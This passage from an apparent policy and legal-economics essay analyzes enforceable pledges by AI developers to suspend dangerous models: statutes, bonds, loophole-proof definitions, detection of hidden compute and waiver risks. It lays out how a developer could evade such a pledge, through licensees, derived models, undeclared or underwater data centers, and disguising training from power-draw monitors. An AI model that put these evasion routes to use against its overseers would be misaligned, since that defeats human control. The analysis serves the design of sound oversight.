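For companies, a law could remove most of these obstacles. A fine or forfeiture under a statute isn't a contractual penalty, and *Clark v. Barnard* suggests that a state could keep the whole bond. A bankrupt company must still obey safety law while it operates. Directors would have no power to refuse, so shareholders could hardly accuse them of giving that power away. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest answer to the antitrust problem, because competitors that each obey a legal duty to stop are not conspiring. A law would also bind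 developers that would never sign a pledge.

Congress has passed no such law, and one looks unlikely soon. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that President Trump rejected the companies' September calls for regulation. Perez reports that his June 2026 executive order on advanced AI doesn't specify who may halt a deployed model. The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory approval of new models.

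The government's June order against two of Anthropic's models showed that it can act without a statute, but the episode is also a reason to have one. According to Perez, the order disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Access returned in stages and was complete by July 1, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the reported method of bypassing its safeguards. A good statute would set out in advance what evidence justifies a stop and what has to change before the model can restart.

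The main objection is that a legislature can repeal a law as easily as it passed it. A developer that cannot escape a contract might find it cheaper to lobby for repeal, especially if voters rely on its models. Congress could also override a state's law, and a national-security order could require a developer to keep a model running despite its pledge.

A contract can partly protect a pledge against repeal of the statute. The developer could promise in a separate agreement to suspend its model whether or not the statute remains in force, and back the promise with money already in escrow. Each developer should make its own promise, without reference to what its rivals do, because repeal would remove a joint pledge's protection from antitrust law, while individual pledges could continue.

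## Moving the work elsewhere and agreeing to waive the pledge

A legally enforceable pledge can fail without anyone breaking its terms. The developer may switch off the named model and do the same work with something the pledge doesn't mention. Or everyone with the right to enforce the pledge may agree to waive it once the trigger has occurred. Bonds, outside off-switches and automatic triggers are vulnerable to both problems.

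### Obeying the pledge while the work goes on

Suppose a laboratory finds that Model 7 can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and its developer switches it off on time, as it had pledged. The work could still continue in several ways:

- A sister company that never signed the pledge runs a copy.
- A licensee that bought the right to run Model 7 two years ago takes over the developer's customers.
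- The developer releases Model 7.1, which it made by training Model 7 a little further.
- The developer's staff use a copy in a data center that nobody declared.

The pledge has to be worded to cover the sister company, the licensee and Model 7.1, because otherwise an auditor could truthfully certify that the developer had stopped running Model 7. Using the undeclared data center would breach the pledge under almost any wording, but someone would have to find the data center first.

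A pledge can define what has to stop in four ways, each of which leaves a different gap.

| What the pledge names | Example | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| A system | Model 7 and every model derived from its weights | A model trained from scratch, or on Model 7's answers, with the same dangerous ability |
| A company | Any model that fails the test, if the developer or a company it controls runs it | Licensees, partners, and a business that the developer sold before the trigger |
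| Computing capacity | All but 10,000 of the developer's chips | The dangerous model, on the chips that remain |
| A service | Answers to customers' questions about laboratory biology | The developer's own use, and questions that get past the filter |

Capacity is the easiest of these for outsiders to check, and proposals to limit training often use it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. The treaty would ban large training runs but let existing models keep running. Countries would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

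That limit makes sense for training, since 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned amount. It would be far too loose for a suspension. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, and that model could start answering questions about pathogens the same day. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that limits on computing also go out of date, because better algorithms need less of it.

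It is probably safest to define the covered models by ability, so that the pledge applies to every model that scores above the limit on the named tests, whatever its name and however the developer made it. A new model might not have taken the tests yet, so the contract should treat it as covered if it is at least as capable as Model 7 in general and the laboratory hasn't cleared it. Scher and colleagues similarly presume that unauthorized development beyond the treaty's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended. The drawback is that one bad test result could stop several products, which makes the pledge more expensive to keep.

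The pledge also has to cover dealings with other companies. If it covers only companies that the developer controls, the developer can sell 51 percent of a subsidiary to a friendly investor and keep buying the subsidiary's output. It is better to prohibit helping too, for example by having the developer promise not to supply, fund or buy from anyone running a covered model. The draft treaty takes this approach to banned research. It forbids countries to fund, host, supervise or supply such research, partly to deal with cases where a company in one country has an employee in a second who operates chips in a third. The developer's licenses need a suspension clause from the start, so that it can cut off a licensee without breaching the license. The developer cannot recall a model whose weights are already public, however the pledge is worded.

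### Finding undeclared computing

Under the draft treaty, countries would update their registers of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. They could not split a cluster or rotate chips among sites to avoid monitoring, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. A company's pledge could copy all these rules.

Small clusters would still be hard to find. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They expect the smallest to take two years. Koopmanschap and Barten write that a data center with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on such a small building. They add that one with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and that 100 chips fit in a 12-meter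 container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner is actively hiding the site.

Sales records provide another way to search. They link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. Some of those could be in unusual places, such as the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easily outsiders could detect data centers there. It is unclear whether an underwater site could be large enough to train a leading model, but running one takes much less computing power.

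Monitoring works much better on chips that inspectors can reach. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training as ordinary use. For three of these, a detector hardened against other disguises still caught at least 99 percent of the training.

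This is impressive, but it helps a training pause more than a suspension, because a suspended model and its permitted replacement would both show up as ordinary use. Scher and colleagues also think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. Their fallback would suit a suspension well. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off.

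Inspectors also need permission to enter a suspicious building. The draft treaty gives a country 24 hours to admit them, during which others may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. But every member of an executive council must approve each inspection, and at first the council would consist only of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centers. A developer's pledge should let the auditor choose the site and time without anyone's approval.

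### From detection to deterrence

A smaller hidden operation is harder to find but earns less. The figures below are invented and use the same 0.75 chance as before that the custodian collects the bond once somebody detects a breach. The last column applies the condition *qF* ≥ *G*.

| Hidden operation | Gain from breach | Chance of detection | Smallest sufficient bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips, serving customers through a front company | $12 billion | 0.95 | $16.8 billion |
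| 10,000 chips, for the developer's own research | $5 billion | 0.60 | $11.1 billion |
| 1,000 chips, for its best research team | $2 billion | 0.10 | $26.7 billion |
| 16 chips, for a few people | $50 million | 0.01 | $6.7 billion |

A $20 billion bond would deter every operation here except the one with 1,000 chips. The parties should therefore size the bond for the operation whose combination of gain and secrecy makes it hardest to deter, which may not be the one with the largest gain. Less profitable operations can be just as dangerous, because a single copy on 16 chips could be enough to help somebody make a pathogen.

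Employees may be more useful than satellites for finding the medium-sized operations. If ten people know about the 1,000 chips and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting them, the overall chance of detection rises from 10 percent to about 69 percent, and a bond of $3.9 billion is enough. The real improvement would be smaller because the developer would choose people it trusted. The draft treaty would offer whistleblowers asylum and void confidentiality agreements that prevent such reports. It does not pay whistleblowers; Scher and colleagues note that payment might look like bribing citizens to betray their country. This is less of a problem for a company's pledge, which could offer a reward.

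How quickly cheating is detected also matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development together but could each resume in secret. In an illustrative example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to a country, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and getting caught in time is worth 1.0, because the other country then resumes as well. Successful cheating therefore gains 0.7 over keeping the agreement, while getting caught in time reduces the payoff from cheating by 2.2, so a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter it. That threshold is encouragingly low, but a country that cheated anyway would then succeed 68 percent of the time.

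In Gan's example, the cheat initially needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, and monitors reach the 32 percent chance if they take 31 months on average to find a breach. At that rate, they would have only about an 8 percent chance of finding one during a 12-week suspension, and deterring the developer with $12 billion to gain would take a bond of about $190 billion. If evidence of the breach survived and investigators kept searching at the same rate for another year, the chance would rise to 38 percent and the bond could fall to about $43 billion. This is another reason for the custodian to hold the bond for an extra year, even though finding a breach that late would not stop the model.

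A joint pause becomes harder to protect the longer it lasts, because the countries keep acquiring chips. A country that cheats needs 12 months to catch up at the start, but only 5.7 months two years later. In the example, voluntary cooperation can last until month 18.9, or month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much.

### Why everyone may prefer a waiver

Detecting a breach achieves nothing if the people who could impose the penalty would rather waive it. *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) analyzes a firm that tries to keep a competitor out of its market by signing a contract with its workers. The contract is meant to commit the firm to producing so much that the competitor would regret entering. But once the competitor has entered, the firm and its workers can both do better by agreeing to produce less. If everyone has the same information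 and the firm and its workers remain free to renegotiate, the competitor foresees this and enters anyway.

The developer, the auditor and the custodian sign a suspension pledge to convince outsiders, such as a regulator, that the model will stop running if the trigger occurs. By the time it does, the regulator has already dropped its licensing rule, and the signatories may all want the model to keep running.

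Courts will seldom object if the parties to a pledge agree to waive it. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990) notes that courts do not typically interfere when the parties to a contract agree to replace it. A clause forbidding changes helps little, because the same parties can agree to delete it, as the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo observed in 1919. An outsider who holds the key to a model can also agree to hand over the key.

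The European Union's budget rules are a discouraging example. Under rules adopted in 1997, countries that use the euro risked fines if they ran deficits above 3 percent of GDP for too long. In November 2003, when France and Germany were getting close to being fined, the EU's finance ministers voted to put the proceedings on hold. Ministers who might need the same leniency later had little reason to insist on enforcement. In 2011 the EU made it harder for governments to block proposed fines. But when Spain and Portugal missed their targets in 2016, the European Commission itself recommended fines of zero, and the ministers agreed.

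If *w* is the chance that the parties waive the penalty, the expected penalty falls from *qF* to *q*(1 − *w*)*F*. The developer with $12 billion to gain and a 0.6 chance of losing its bond needs a $20 billion bond if nobody ever waives. The bond has to be $22.2 billion if the parties waive one time in ten and $200 billion if they waive nine times in ten, and no bond is large enough if they always waive.

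Some penalties are less likely to be waived because the party imposing them gains by doing so. In Gan's example, a country that catches the other cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 if it resumes its own development and 0.6 if it waits, so its threat to resume is believable. But that kind of penalty restarts the work the agreement had stopped.

### Two developers, an auditor and an outsider

Suppose two developers have pledged to suspend similar models for 12 weeks if an auditor finds that either model can help a novice make a pathogen. The auditor finds that both can. The developers and the auditor can waive the pledge if all three agree, and all three would gain by doing so. To use invented numbers, Developer A would earn an extra $12 billion, Developer B would earn an extra $8 billion, and the auditor would keep $100 million of future work that it expects to lose if it insists on the suspension.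 All three sign the waiver, and both models keep running.

Now suppose the waiver also needs the signature of whoever would receive the forfeited bonds. The result depends on who that is.

| Party | Effect of a waiver | Does it sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Gains $12 billion | Yes |
| Developer B | Gains $8 billion | Yes |
| Auditor | Gains $100 million | Yes |
| A research charity as beneficiary | None | Yes, for a small payment |
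| A public health agency as beneficiary | Expects to lose $32 billion | No |

The charity receives the bonds only if the developers break the pledge. If it refuses to sign a waiver, the developers will probably suspend their models and the charity will get nothing, so it would be better off accepting $50 million to sign. Schelling saw the same weakness in the house buyer's bet. A right to the money therefore doesn't make somebody a good guardian of the pledge.

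The health agency would have to deal with a pandemic. At the earlier estimate of $16 billion in expected losses per model, a waiver costs the public $32 billion. The developers and the auditor together gain only $20.1 billion, so they can't offer the agency enough to agree to the waiver. The developers can predict this, so they will prepare to suspend their models.

If the risk from each model were a tenth as high, the expected loss would be $3.2 billion. The developers could pay the agency $10 billion, and all four parties would be better off. This might be sensible if the estimate were reliable and the money reached the people at risk, but many of them would live in other countries. The contract could instead forbid any payment for consent. The agency would then block some waivers that would do more good than harm, which seems acceptable when the danger is a pandemic.

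The agency's officials would not personally lose $32 billion, and their government might want the models running. Requiring consent from a second representative, perhaps appointed by another country, would offer some protection.

Under section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the parties cannot change a promise made for an outsider's benefit if the promise rules out such changes. Under English law, once the outsider has told the promisor that it accepts the benefit, the parties generally need its consent to change the promise. The health agency should therefore accept the benefit in writing when the developers sign.

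The draft treaty has no comparable outsider. Its executive council can amend it by consensus, which Scher and colleagues think would protect it from short-term pressure to relax the limits. That works as long as the United States and China disagree. If both wanted a waiver, no other member could stop them, although every member would share the risk. It also matters who can change rules enforced by chips. Petrie and colleagues note that this power could belong to anyone from a chip's owner to a group of states.

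### Other ways to make a waiver harder

A forfeited bond is fairly safe from renegotiation after a breach. Baliga and Sjöström's *Contracting with Third Parties* points out that a fine is a transfer from one person to another. The recipient would lose whatever the developer saved by canceling it, so they have nothing to gain jointly. The risky period is between the trigger and the deadline for stopping, when nobody yet has a claim to the money.

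One remedy is to require consent from many beneficiaries, since a developer would struggle to reach a deal with all of them. After Argentina defaulted on its bonds in 2001, for example, holders of about 93 percent of the debt eventually accepted much smaller payments, but the others refused, and some of them collected billions of dollars in 2016 after suing in New York. But if a thousand hospitals each had a veto over a waiver, one could hold out for money even when the waiver was clearly justified. Many newer government bonds let 75 percent of the holders bind the rest. A pledge could use the same threshold and count silence as a refusal, because few beneficiaries with a small stake would read the notice.

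A simpler option is to delay when waivers take effect. With a 90-day delay, for example, a waiver signed after a 12-week suspension begins would come too late to shorten it. The developer might sign one earlier because it expects a bad test result, so a waiver should not apply to any trigger that occurs before it takes effect. Changes that make the pledge stricter shouldn't have to wait. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body tighten limits immediately in an urgent case, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it.

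Publication is the weakest remedy by itself. Anthropic published its decision to drop its pause commitment, and nobody had the power to stop it. Publication mainly supports the other remedies, because beneficiaries can't object to a waiver they don't know about. Publishing the contract at the start also matters. *Commitment without Reputation* shows how well a renegotiable contract can work as a commitment when outsiders can observe it. The custodian should ignore any unpublished waiver or secret side agreement.

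Private information can sometimes help too. Dewatripont finds that a contract may still deter the competitor if the firm or its workers know something the other side doesn't. Under a suspension pledge, the developer might seek a waiver by claiming to have fixed the model's safeguards. A careful auditor that couldn't check this would expect a developer with broken safeguards to say the same, and would refuse both. This works only if the auditor has something to lose from a bad waiver.

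*Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (1992) contrasts contracts, which the parties can quickly renegotiate, with capital investment, which is harder to undo. A backup scheduling system in every hospital will still be there when the trigger occurs, and it reduces the pressure for a waiver. Deleting the only copies of a model's weights would be even more final, but it would be a terrible response to a false alarm.

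### The case for allowing some waivers

A pledge that cannot be waived could do serious harm. The test named in the pledge might turn out to measure the wrong thing, or an epidemic might begin during the suspension when the suspended model is the best tool for designing a vaccine. A developer that foresees such cases may refuse to sign. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise computing limits quickly for a related reason, although they worry that old limits will become too loose.

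Economists disagree about how far people should be able to bind themselves. Jolls (1997), in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments*, argues that parties can benefit from having to keep their original contract even when both later want to change it, and suggests that contract law could make such commitments easier. But many economists doubt that parties can rule out renegotiation in practice (Schmitz 2005). The case for binding is stronger for a suspension pledge than for most contracts, because the people a bad waiver would harm are usually not parties to the pledge.

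A contract can permit some changes and exclude others. Hart and Moore (2004), in *Agreeing Now to Agree Later*, treat a contract as a list of outcomes. The parties rule out everything that isn't on the list and bargain later over the outcomes that are. A suspension pledge could let the parties replace a faulty test, extend a hospital's grace period, or restart the model for a named emergency under the auditor's supervision. It could rule out returning the bond during a suspension, removing the trigger, or replacing the beneficiary without its consent.

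A limited power like this need not weaken the pledge much. If reviewers wrongly excused one breach in ten, a bond about 11 percent larger would make up for it. But the model should stay off while the reviewers decide, as it should during a dispute over evidence.
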